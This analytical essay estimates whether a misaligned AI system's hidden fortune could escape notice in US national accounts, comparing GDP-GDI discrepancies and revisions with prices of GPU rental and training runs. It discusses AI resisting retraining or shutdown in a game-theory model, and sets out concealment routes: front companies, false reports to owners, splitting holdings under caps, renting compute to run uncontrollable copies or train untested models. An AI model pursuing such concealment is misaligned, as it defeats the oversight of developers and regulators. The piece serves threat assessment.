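# What Dangerous AI Actions Cost, Compared with the Errors in Economic Statistics

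## Why compare the price of dangerous actions with errors in economic statistics?

National accounts are the official record of what an economy produces, earns and spends. They contain errors because statisticians build them from incomplete surveys, tax returns and company reports. In a large economy, these errors leave tens or hundreds of billions of dollars unexplained. This hardly matters for most purposes, because the amount is a small fraction of total output.

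Errors in economic statistics matter here because an AI system's wealth could go unnoticed within them. AI systems already write software and buy things for their users, and several writers have proposed that more advanced systems should own property outright. Suppose an AI system came to control a fortune that neither its developer nor any authority knew about. The fortune might be enormous for a household or a laboratory but too small to move a national statistic. It might also be large enough to rent a great deal of computing power, hire people, or pay for a political campaign. Whether it should alarm people who work on AI safety depends partly on the cost of safety-relevant actions, meaning actions that could contribute to large-scale harm or to a loss of human control over AI.

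### Proposals to let AI systems own property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most developed case for AI property. It considers systems that are about as capable as people, can plan strategically, and have goals that only partly match those of their makers ("misaligned" systems). Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that built it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than one with an overlap of 80%, so the company has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. Either would end the system's pursuit of its own goals, so the system has reason to resist, and the company, expecting resistance, has reason to act first.

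Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 rather than 3,000, or 1,000 rather than nothing), so both attack and get 1,000 each.

A contract not to attack would not help, since no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce small bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side and the parties can repeat it indefinitely, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 an attack would have brought. To support its right to contract, the system would also need a right to own property, so that it could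 keep its proceeds, and a right to sue for harm, so that it would not be bargaining under threat of destruction.

The arithmetic depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges required. That seems too quick. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. For a slightly less patient party, no number of exchanges would be enough. The payoffs are schematic, so this hardly refutes the argument, but it does show that trade keeps the peace only where the gains from continuing it are large compared with the gain from attacking.

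Salib and Goldstein concede that wealth can change the size of that prize. The rights they recommend would let AI systems accumulate resources, which a system could spend on data and computing power to improve itself, or on weapons and political influence. They worry that a moderately powerful system could use its wealth to reach a position where it neither fears conflict with people nor gains from trading with them. Even so, they propose legal limits on how AI systems use wealth, rather than on how much they own. AI systems might have to refrain from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. Because many breaches would do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how far a breach had helped the system towards ungovernable power.

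Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* reaches a similar recommendation by a different argument. Property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear losing their own rights, which would damage the economy. An AI system with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's does not require human labour to stay valuable to AI systems in the long run, because people could live entirely off rents and dividends. Assadi also argues that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would recover their training costs only from systems willing to repay them, and so would have more reason to solve alignment.

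In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan raised a natural objection that once people produce nothing, AI systems that still work could draw a line between the useful and the useless, dispossess the useless, and feel quite safe. Assadi answered that a system useful today will later be obsolete but still have its savings, so it has no interest in establishing that the obsolete may be robbed. This is a decent answer as long as AI progress continues and no single system, or tightly coordinated group of systems, outpaces everyone else. Assadi grants that property rights would do little if one did. He guessed that the risk of extinction or something comparable would be 5 to 10% with property rights in place, and perhaps double that without them.

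Assadi sets no limit on AI wealth. The rights would go only to future systems with goals that persist across contexts, but those systems could own anything a person may own, including shares and land. Assadi expects AI systems to control most property eventually, more or less regardless of what people decide.

The idea of capping what AI systems can own comes from a commenter in *AI rights for human safety*, a forum thread about the Salib-Goldstein paper, who feared that they would end up owning everything. Salib had already written in the thread that AI systems might hold almost all property while people remained immensely wealthy by present standards. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a post that defends the same rights on grounds of economic growth, favors taxing large fortunes and redistributing them, whoever holds them. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems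 ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need. It raises the worry that such a system might quietly prepare a takeover, and relies on the presence of many rival AI systems as a safeguard.

All of these limits need enforcement. To apply a cap, someone has to add up what an AI system holds, including whatever it holds under other names. If a system spread $10 billion evenly over a hundred companies, each would hold $100 million and go unnoticed under a cap of $1 billion. A ban on buying weapons needs someone to trace payments, and a tax needs an assessment. Salib and Goldstein address part of this problem by suggesting that AI systems disclose information to regulators, log their use of computing power, and have no comprehensive right to privacy. But disclosure rules would show regulators only what somebody discloses, whereas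 national accounts at least attempt to cover the whole economy. It is therefore natural to ask how big an undeclared fortune would have to be before it showed up in those accounts.

### Ownership and control under present law

For now, AI systems own nothing. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. Some of the newer bills, such as those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, explicitly bar AI systems from owning property. The enacted laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI rights, and they change little in the short run because AI systems had no rights to lose.

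An AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, so anyone who deals with it may refuse to keep their side of the deal. Its owner may also take whatever it earns. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib thought that a bank probably could not lawfully open an account for an AI system, and pointed out that any coins in a system's digital wallet belong by default to the company that owns the system.

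AI agents are gaining control over money faster than the law is adapting. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents transact with each other (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*). By September, Mastercard and Visa were both developing ways for agents to buy on shoppers' behalf, though many shoppers remained wary of letting a bot make the final decision (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Instructions to agents can be very general. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that carried out this instruction would make most of the decisions about the money without owning any of it.

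*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) observes that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". A company, for example, is a legal person that can own property, and AI Frontiers notes that the state bans leave open whether AI agents could run one. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents do not yet have the identity and registration systems that tie a human trader to a name. They describe two ways to build these systems. The state could require a registered human or organisation to answer for each agent, though courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee. It could instead make agents legal persons, with assets in their own names that a court could seize.

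Until something of the kind exists, an AI system can conceal wealth without forging documents, because every asset it controls is recorded under somebody else's name. Concealed AI wealth means assets that an AI system controls in practice but that no record shows as its own. An account run by a trading program doesn't qualify if its owner reads the statements and can close it, because the program is then a tool. The worrying accounts are those whose owner has stopped checking, believes false reports from the system, or is a company with no attentive human behind it.

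### What national accounts can and cannot show

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of an economy's output by adding up spending. Gross domestic income (GDI) measures the same output by adding up incomes. The two should be equal, since every dollar that one person spends is a dollar that another receives. On an island whose entire economy is one bakery, for example, the islanders might spend $1,000 a year on bread. If the bakery pays $700 in wages and keeps $300 as profit, GDP and GDI are both $1,000. But if the baker reports a profit of only $280, measured GDI drops to $980, which is $20 less than GDP.

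If they disagreed only when somebody cheated, any gap would reveal cheating. But suppose the gap also varies by up to $20 either way from year to year, for reasons nobody can identify. A hidden income of $200 would still stand out, but one of $5 would not. The island's noise floor, the size below which nobody can tell a real change in a statistic from measurement error, is about $20.

The baker also has $4,000 in savings. That is a stock, an amount held at one moment, whereas the $300 of profit is a flow, an amount per year. GDP and GDI record only flows, so if the baker gave all $4,000 to a cousin, neither total would change. A concealed fortune is also a stock, and it could affect the totals only through the income it earns or the spending it pays for. Even then, if a front company reports its purchases correctly and its suppliers report their incomes correctly, the totals agree and don't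 show who gave the orders. The noise floor therefore somewhat overstates how well the statistics can detect a hidden fortune, since one well above it might still leave no visible gap.

### Two thresholds and a ten-billion-dollar fortune

The comparison involves two thresholds. The detection threshold is the smallest sum that the statistics could reveal. The purchase threshold is the smallest sum that could buy a dangerous action, and it depends on what is being bought, such as computing power or political access. If the purchase threshold is higher, any fortune large enough to be dangerous would also be large enough to show in the national accounts. If it is lower, some dangerous fortunes would not show. With invented thresholds of $50 billion a year for detection and $100 million for purchase, an AI system could spend up to 500 times the price of the action in a single year without being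 detected. The prices are needed to establish how far apart the thresholds are. A low price does not prove that an AI system would need only money, and whether undetected wealth matters for safety requires a separate argument.

The comparison uses a hypothetical fortune of $10 billion as a reference point, not a forecast. The fortune can be spent only once, whether on a single purchase of $10 billion or on twenty of $500 million. If it is instead invested at a 5% return, it yields $500 million a year without reducing the capital. Spending $1 billion at the end of each year, while the remainder earns 5%, would exhaust it in a little over fourteen years. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of output a year, so spending the entire fortune within a year would equal about 0.03% of annual output, and spending only the annual return would equal less than 0.002%.

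The difference between stock and flow makes concealment easier. If the detection threshold is again the invented $50 billion a year, a system that spent only its 5% return would need a fortune of $1 trillion to reach it, a hundred times the fortune imagined here.

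## How large are the unexplained gaps in national accounts?

The island's accounts went wrong because one baker understated a profit. The United States has millions of businesses, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the national accounts, cannot inspect all their books. It estimates spending and income from different records, which is why GDP and GDI do not match, according to *Real gross domestic income*, a page in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The published difference, GDP minus GDI, is called the statistical discrepancy.

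Payments from patients and insurers to a private hospital enter GDP partly through a quarterly Census Bureau survey of service businesses. The wages and profits those payments support enter GDI through payroll records and tax returns. The survey may miss a new clinic, the hospital may count a December bill in January, and its owners may report less profit than they made. The error on the spending side need not equal the error on the income side.

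If true output is *Y*, then measured GDP is *Y* + *a* and measured GDI is *Y* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the errors. The discrepancy is GDP minus GDI, or *a* − *b*, so any error the two measures share cancels out. A small discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that the accounts are right. If BEA missed $200 billion of spending and the matching $200 billion of income, the discrepancy would be zero.

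### The US discrepancy since 2021

In June 2026, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy, Transactions* (2026) listed the discrepancy as $37.8 billion for 2021, −$0.4 billion for 2022, $325.9 billion for 2023, $296.3 billion for 2024 and $229.6 billion for 2025. A positive figure means the Bureau of Economic Analysis counted more spending than income. The gap was hundreds of billions of dollars in each year from 2023 to 2025, so "tens of billions" would understate it for those years.

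The gaps look more modest as a share of the economy. FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* (2026) gives 1.2% for 2023, 1.0% for 2024 and 0.7% for 2025. An economist studying growth can tolerate an error of 1%. The dollar amounts are large because the US economy is large, with a GDP of $30,762 billion in 2025 according to FRED's *2025, Table 1.7.5. Relation of Gross Domestic Product, Gross National Product*. In a $1 trillion economy with proportionate errors, the gap would be at most about $12 billion, and a $10 billion fortune spent there within a year would be about as large as that. "Tens of billions" describes the gaps in economies of a few trillion dollars much better than those in the United States.

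Nobody can say with confidence which of the two measures is wrong. BEA considers GDP more reliable because its sources are timelier and broader. A financial blog post, MishTalk's *Significant Negative Revisions to First Quarter 2026 GDP* (2026), sides with the economists who prefer GDI, unless tax evasion explains the gap. A positive gap is more suspicious if GDP is right, because some people or companies are then earning income that BEA does not count, as a hidden earner would. If GDI is right, BEA has overestimated spending and there may be no missing income.

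All five yearly figures predate BEA's annual update of 30 September 2026, which could have changed any of them. The update reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County* (2026). Growth rates published since then don't suggest that the gap is closing quickly. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that, after adjustment for inflation, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and GDI at 4.4%, which is close enough to leave the gap about the same size.

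### How large a shift would stand out?

To be noticeable, a hidden fortune would have to move the discrepancy by more than its usual variation, which the standard deviation measures. The five values average $177.8 billion. The values for 2021 and 2022 are $140.0 billion and $178.2 billion below the average, and those for the next three years are $148.0 billion, $118.5 billion and $51.8 billion above it. Squaring these differences, adding them, dividing by four (one fewer than the number of values) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of $150 billion.

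By a common convention, a value stands out if it lies more than two standard deviations from the average. Here that means a shift of more than $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP. If the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary noise would produce a shift that large, up or down, about once in twenty years.

Even a shift of exactly $300 billion would be missed about half the time, because in any given year the ordinary error is as likely to offset part of the shift as to add to it. The shift would have to be nearly $500 billion for the total to have a 90% chance of crossing the $300 billion line.

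Five values are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Even if they were independent draws from a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from $90 billion to $430 billion, so the two-standard-deviation line could be anywhere from $180 billion to $860 billion. The values are also hardly independent, since the two small gaps came before the three large ones.

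DBnomics' *Statistical discrepancy (line 24)* (2025) lists the gap for every quarter from 1947 to early 2025. The standard deviation for the whole series is $86 billion, which is misleadingly low because the economy was small in the early decades and a typical gap was a few billion dollars. The yearly averages from 2005 to 2024 have a standard deviation of about $125 billion, so a line drawn at two standard deviations would be at $250 billion. Measured income exceeded measured spending by about $210 billion in 2006 and fell short of it by about $190 billion in 2009. The economy was smaller then, so errors of the same proportion would be larger in dollars today.

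A reasonable working figure for the noise floor is $300 billion a year, but no conclusion should depend on its exact value. The $10 billion in the earlier example would be one-thirtieth of that if it were all spent within one year, and the yearly return on it would be one six-hundredth. An AI system earning a 5% return would need to control $6 trillion to reach $300 billion a year. The detection threshold of $50 billion a year used earlier as an illustration was, if anything, too low.

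Averaging over several years might make smaller hidden flows detectable. If a flow continued for five years, an analyst could compare the average gap in those years with the average in the previous five, and random errors would partly cancel within each average. If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of $150 billion, a difference of about $190 billion would be detectable. But errors that persist from one year to the next cancel much less, and the analyst would have to wait for five years of data. If a system had spent its money in the first year, there would be no lasting shift to detect.

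### How much the figures change afterwards

The calculation so far treats each year's discrepancy as final, but BEA revises it for years. The largest recent revision was to the first quarter of 2024. In June 2024, FRED's *Net lending or net borrowing (-), NIPAs* (2024) put that quarter's discrepancy at $645.7 billion at an annual rate, the amount a full year at the same pace would produce. By June 2025, the DBnomics figure for the same quarter was $124.9 billion. The revisions had removed more than $520 billion, about four-fifths of the gap that someone might have taken as evidence of a vast hidden income.

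Revisions can widen the gap as well as shrink it. The quarterly figures available in June 2024 imply a discrepancy of about $510 billion for 2023. The estimate for that year was $245 billion in June 2025 and $326 billion in June 2026. The table compares the yearly estimates available in June 2025, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy (Calculated from Components), Transactions* (2025), with those available in June 2026.

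| Year | June 2025 estimate ($ billion) | June 2026 estimate ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.6 | 37.8 | +36.2 |
| 2022 | −75.6 | −0.4 | +75.2 |
| 2023 | 244.6 | 325.9 | +81.2 |
| 2024 | 192.2 | 296.3 | +104.1 |

The average change is $74 billion, more than seven times the ten-billion-dollar example. The near-perfect match for 2022 also depends on when one looks, because a year earlier the same statistic showed income $76 billion above spending.

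Much of the delay comes from tax data. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), tabulations of the 2023 tax returns of corporations, partnerships and sole proprietors were due to enter the accounts only in September 2026, and even preliminary data for 2024 would not be available. If a front company began to earn money in January 2024, BEA could not compare its estimates with that year's tax tabulations until the 2027 update at the earliest, and the fortune could be spent by then.

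Growth rates are similarly noisy. In August 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.5%. Five weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it to 2.2%, mainly because of higher estimates of investment and of consumer and government spending. A difference of 0.7 points in annualised growth is about 0.17% of a quarter's output, or roughly $13 billion, which is more than the ten-billion-dollar fortune. Over the same months, BEA's estimate of GDI growth for the quarter rose from 2.2% to 2.6%, then fell to 2.3%.

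Some revisions reflect only a new way of adjusting for inflation. BEA planned to replace its unpublished price data for legal services in the September update because they moved erratically and did not fit its other sources. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that a revised price index in the same update raised real personal income excluding government transfers from below its January 2025 level to 1.6% above it. Such changes do not affect the discrepancy, which BEA calculates in current dollars, but they would confuse anyone looking for a hidden fortune in real incomes or growth.

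People easily read intent into revisions of economic statistics. In November 2026, after BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, President Trump called the first figure fake and demanded an investigation. The economist Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, found revisions at least as large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, or about 13%. On Wolfers' figures, the revision added about 22 cents to every $100 of output, or around $17 billion across the economy that quarter. The estimate changed between October and November because more complete data had arrived.

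### Gaps in the records of saving and wealth

Official records that come closer to measuring wealth have gaps at least as large as those in GDP and GDI, which record only flows, so a hidden fortune might not show up in them either.

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) track who lends, borrows and invests through each type of financial instrument, such as deposits or bonds. Every loan has a borrower and a lender, so the amounts recorded on the two sides should agree. In 2024 the differences across all instruments summed to −$751.8 billion, compared with −$281.4 billion in 2023. The quarterly totals vary more. At annual rates, they were −$1,694.7 billion in the third quarter of 2024, −$97.2 billion in the fourth, and −$1,762.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Positive and negative differences offset each other in these totals, so the errors in individual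 instruments can be larger.

The Federal Reserve also estimates household saving in two ways. It can subtract what households spend from what they earn, or it can add up the assets they acquire and subtract their new debts. The two results should match, but they differ. The Federal Reserve calculates many household holdings by subtraction, assigning to households whatever it has not traced to companies, governments, funds or foreigners. If an AI system held assets through an owner that the Federal Reserve had failed to classify, those assets could well be counted in the household total, where nobody would have reason to question them.

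Records of international transactions also contain a gap. A country's exports, imports, investments and loans should balance, because every purchase has a matching payment, but customs and financial records never quite agree. Statisticians close the difference with a balancing item, usually called net errors and omissions. For the United States, FRED's *Statistical discrepancy* (2026) puts this item at $129.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, −$145.6 billion in the second and −$182.4 billion in the third. These are quarterly amounts, not annual rates. The item fell by $275 billion between the first and second quarters.

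Global accounts have the same problem. One country's export is another's import, and one country's interest payment is another's receipt, so all current-account balances (trade plus cross-border income and transfers) should sum to zero. The reported balances do not, because two countries often record the same transaction differently, or only one of them records it.

The sum of these gaps would not measure hidden money, because one unrecorded cross-border investment can cause errors in the international accounts, the financial accounts and the household estimate at once, and much of the error has nothing to do with concealment. The figures show that estimates of wealth are no more precise than estimates of flows.

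### Why the gap is a poor detector at any size

Better surveys and faster tax data could reduce the noise described so far. But even perfect records of every reported transaction would leave many fortunes hidden, because a fortune widens the gap between GDP and GDI only if it affects one and not the other.

An AI system's actions can widen the discrepancy between GDP and GDI. Suppose a company controlled by an AI system sells $1 billion of software to the public and conceals the profit. If BEA counts the sales through a retail survey but never learns of the income, GDP includes the $1 billion and GDI does not, so the discrepancy rises by $1 billion. Because the noise in the discrepancy is near $300 billion, the company would need to conceal about 300 times as much to attract notice. In this case, better data would at least help detect the concealment.

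Better data of the same kind would not help if the sale is missing as well. Suppose the system secretly pays people for work that neither side reports, so the output is missing from spending and the pay is missing from income. If the missing amount is *h*, measured GDP becomes *Y* − *h* + *a* and measured GDI becomes *Y* − *h* + *b*. The difference is still *a* − *b*, whether *h* is $1 million or $1 trillion. MishTalk makes a similar point about tax evasion, which can remove income from GDI and under-the-table transactions from GDP. The discrepancy therefore captures underground activity only when it is recorded in one measure and not the other.

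Neither GDP nor GDI includes capital gains, because nobody produces anything when an asset rises in price. If an AI system held $5 billion in shares and their price doubled, its fortune could legally grow to $10 billion without it concealing any income that the national accounts are meant to measure.

Spending the money openly may leave even less trace than hiding it. Suppose a front company with no sales rents $1 billion of computing power from a cloud provider, and both companies keep honest books. The accounts would normally treat the rental as a business cost, not as a final purchase. The provider's income rises by $1 billion and the front company reports a loss of $1 billion, so neither GDP nor GDI changes. If an individual rented the same computing power for private use, GDP and GDI would both rise by $1 billion. In both cases, BEA has measured correctly and the discrepancy between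 GDP and GDI stays the same.

The financial accounts have the same limitation. They compare the amount of each asset that people and companies hold with the amount that others have issued. A share held through a front company has a recorded holder, just as one held by a pension fund does, so the totals agree even when it is hidden who controls the front company. An investigator might find out who controls it from bank and company records, but national totals were never designed to measure this.

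## How much computing power could a hidden fortune rent?

A front company could spend $1 billion on computing power without changing the gap between GDP and GDI. AI models run on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, which cloud companies rent out by the GPU-hour (one hour's use of one chip). An AI system with a hidden fortune could rent chips to run copies of an existing model where its developer could not switch them off, train a new model without any safety testing, or try to keep pace with a leading AI company's research. Running one copy of a modest model for a year costs thousands of dollars, a single large training run costs hundreds of millions, and a leading company's computing costs tens of billions a year.

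### The price of a GPU-hour

Nvidia has released better chips since the H100 came out in 2022, but the H100's rental price is the best documented. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. Most observers had expected H100 rental prices to fall as newer chips arrived.

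Prices kept rising. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. By 28 November the price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is 26% above the March figure, but the comparison is only a rough guide to the increase because the March figure comes from a survey of one-year contracts and the November figure is an implied market price. The late-2026 price is high but has a precedent in the first half of 2023, when one-year contracts were $2.70 to $3.40, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

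Some buyers pay much more. Amazon charges $5.97 per GPU-hour for blocks of H100 time reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Newer chips also cost more: EconoTimes' November prices were $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic no faster, and it costs more than twice as much. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in the arithmetic most common in training, and costs 3.2 times as much. Buyers seem to be paying for memory and scarcity as well as speed. At these prices the H100 is the cheapest way to buy raw arithmetic, and SemiAnalysis also found that it can be the best value for training. The calculations below therefore use H100s, at both $2.35 and $2.95 per GPU-hour.

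### Running copies of an existing model

Anyone who wants to run a model on rented chips needs its weights. Some companies publish the weights of their models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in June that these "open-weight" models trailed the leading closed models by about four months overall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Whoever held a hidden fortune could therefore pay to run a strong model, though not the strongest, without stealing one.

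Cloud companies commonly rent H100s in servers of eight, and one server can hold many open-weight models, although the largest may need more. Renting a server for a year costs about $165,000 at $2.35 per chip per hour, or $207,000 at $2.95. At the higher price, the $500 million annual return on the example's $10 billion fortune would pay for about 2,400 servers indefinitely.

Paying by the token can be cheaper. A token is a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. An agent that worked without a break, writing 50 tokens a second and reading ten for each one it wrote, would write 1.6 billion tokens and read 15.8 billion in a year. ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists one seller's prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lightweight Chinese model, as $0.27 per million tokens read and $1.08 per million written. At those prices, the agent would cost about $6,000 a year. At $1.11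 per million tokens, the median across the seller's 16 models, it would cost about $19,000.

The annual return on $10 billion could thus keep between 26,000 and 84,000 agents working around the clock. The range depends heavily on the assumed speed and the ratio of reading to writing. It doesn't account for how good the agents are, and 84,000 copies of a weak model may achieve less than a hundred copies of a strong one. If an agent pays by the token, the seller runs the machine and can cut the agent off. Renting the whole server costs more but gives the customer much more control.

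Even 84,000 agents would be hard to notice among the world's AI systems. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models (the most capable of their day). The agents in the example would be about 0.25% of the lower figure, and would take up a smaller share of the memory if their models needed less of it.

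For a larger operation, suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for a year. The 87.6 million GPU-hours would cost $206 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour, or $258 million at $2.95. These totals assume that the company pays for every hour of the year at a constant price, and they exclude staff and any separate storage charges. Either total is less than a thousandth of the $300 billion noise floor.

### Training a new model once

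The cost of a training run depends on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it needs, how fast each chip can work, and how much of that speed the run actually uses, which engineers call utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine these in a formula that amounts to:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

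The cost of a run is the number of GPU-hours it needs multiplied by the hourly price of a GPU. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 70 million GPU-hours, which cost $165 million at $2.35 an hour or $207 million at $2.95. On 10,000 chips, the run would take 293 days.

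Utilisation of 40% is fairly optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main phase of training at two Chinese companies. Those companies use H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. At 15%, the same run would need 187 million GPU-hours and cost $552 million at $2.95 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu assume no more than 20% for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model improves by trial and error, because the model spends much of that phase generating attempts. If a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest ran at 40%, the cost would rise from $207 million to $269 million. However, 8-bit calculations raise a chip's peak speed by about half in Denain and Wu's figures, which would cut the GPU-hours by about a third if utilisation didn't fall.

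If price and utilisation stay the same, ten times as much computing costs ten times as much. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then cost $1.65 billion at $2.35 per chip-hour, or $2.07 billion at $2.95, and would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same 293 days. Both assumptions are doubtful at that scale, because larger clusters are harder to keep busy and a large order may drive up the price.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimated in 2024 that the cost of final training runs, the ones that produce finished models, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1). It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Actual growth may have been slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which used Epoch AI's database, found in July 2026 that the most expensive run to date had cost hundreds of millions of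 dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023. A tenfold rise over those three and a third years implies that costs doubled each year, while growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised them about eighteenfold.

Companies disclose less about their training than they used to, so the estimate could be missing a more expensive run. These estimates also include only the share of the hardware's cost that a run uses up, whereas a renter must cover the owner's profit too. Allowing for both, a frontier run in 2026 probably costs more than the 10^26 example and less than the 10^27 one. The $10 billion fortune could pay for several such runs.

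A successful run also depends on knowing what to train. Before a final run, a company tests designs at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The share for final runs was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If a hidden buyer needed as much exploratory work relative to its final run as these companies, the $207 million run would require a research computing budget of $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion. Wages would add to that. Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of the total development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, though an AI system that could do the research itself might save much of this.

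A buyer willing to trail the leading developers could spend far less. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai paid outside suppliers $216 million in the year to June 2025. The annual return on $10 billion would cover either bill. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can save on experiments by reading publications, studying the leaders' models or training on their output. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for such training. The evidence for these savings is mixed, because Z.ai's split between experiments and final training runs was close to OpenAI's. An AI system that had helped to build a frontier model might already know much of how to do it, in which case an estimate based on OpenAI's ratio would greatly overstate what it needed to spend.

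### Matching a leading laboratory

A $10 billion fortune looks much smaller beside what the leading laboratories now spend. Anthropic disclosed its spending in 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers. It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news report on the filing.

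Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

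If half of Anthropic's computing still goes to research, that half costs about $20 billion a year. The $10 billion fortune in the example could match that spending for six months. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled again over the next year, the fortune would last about six weeks at the new rate. So trying to outspend a leading laboratory would use up a fortune that could otherwise run tens of thousands of agents indefinitely.

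But even a leading laboratory's spending is small compared with the errors in the national accounts. The table compares each price with the noise floor of $300 billion a year, using the November price of $2.95 for rentals.

| Purchase | Price | Share of the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| One server of eight H100s for a year | $207,000 | less than 0.001% |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | $207 million | 0.07% |
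| 10,000 H100s for a year | $258 million | 0.09% |
| Training run of 10^27 FLOP | $2.07 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 annual rate | about $40 billion | 13% |

The purchase threshold is below the detection threshold in every row. In principle, a second Anthropic could pay its computing bills without standing out in the gap between GDP and GDI. But it would need a fortune much larger than $10 billion, because at a 5% return it takes $800 billion to yield $40 billion a year.

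### Would anyone have the chips to rent?

At $2.35 an hour, $10 billion would rent about 486,000 H100s for a year. At $2.95, it would rent about 387,000, which together have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Either rental would be possible only if someone had that many chips to spare, and in 2026 hardly anyone did.

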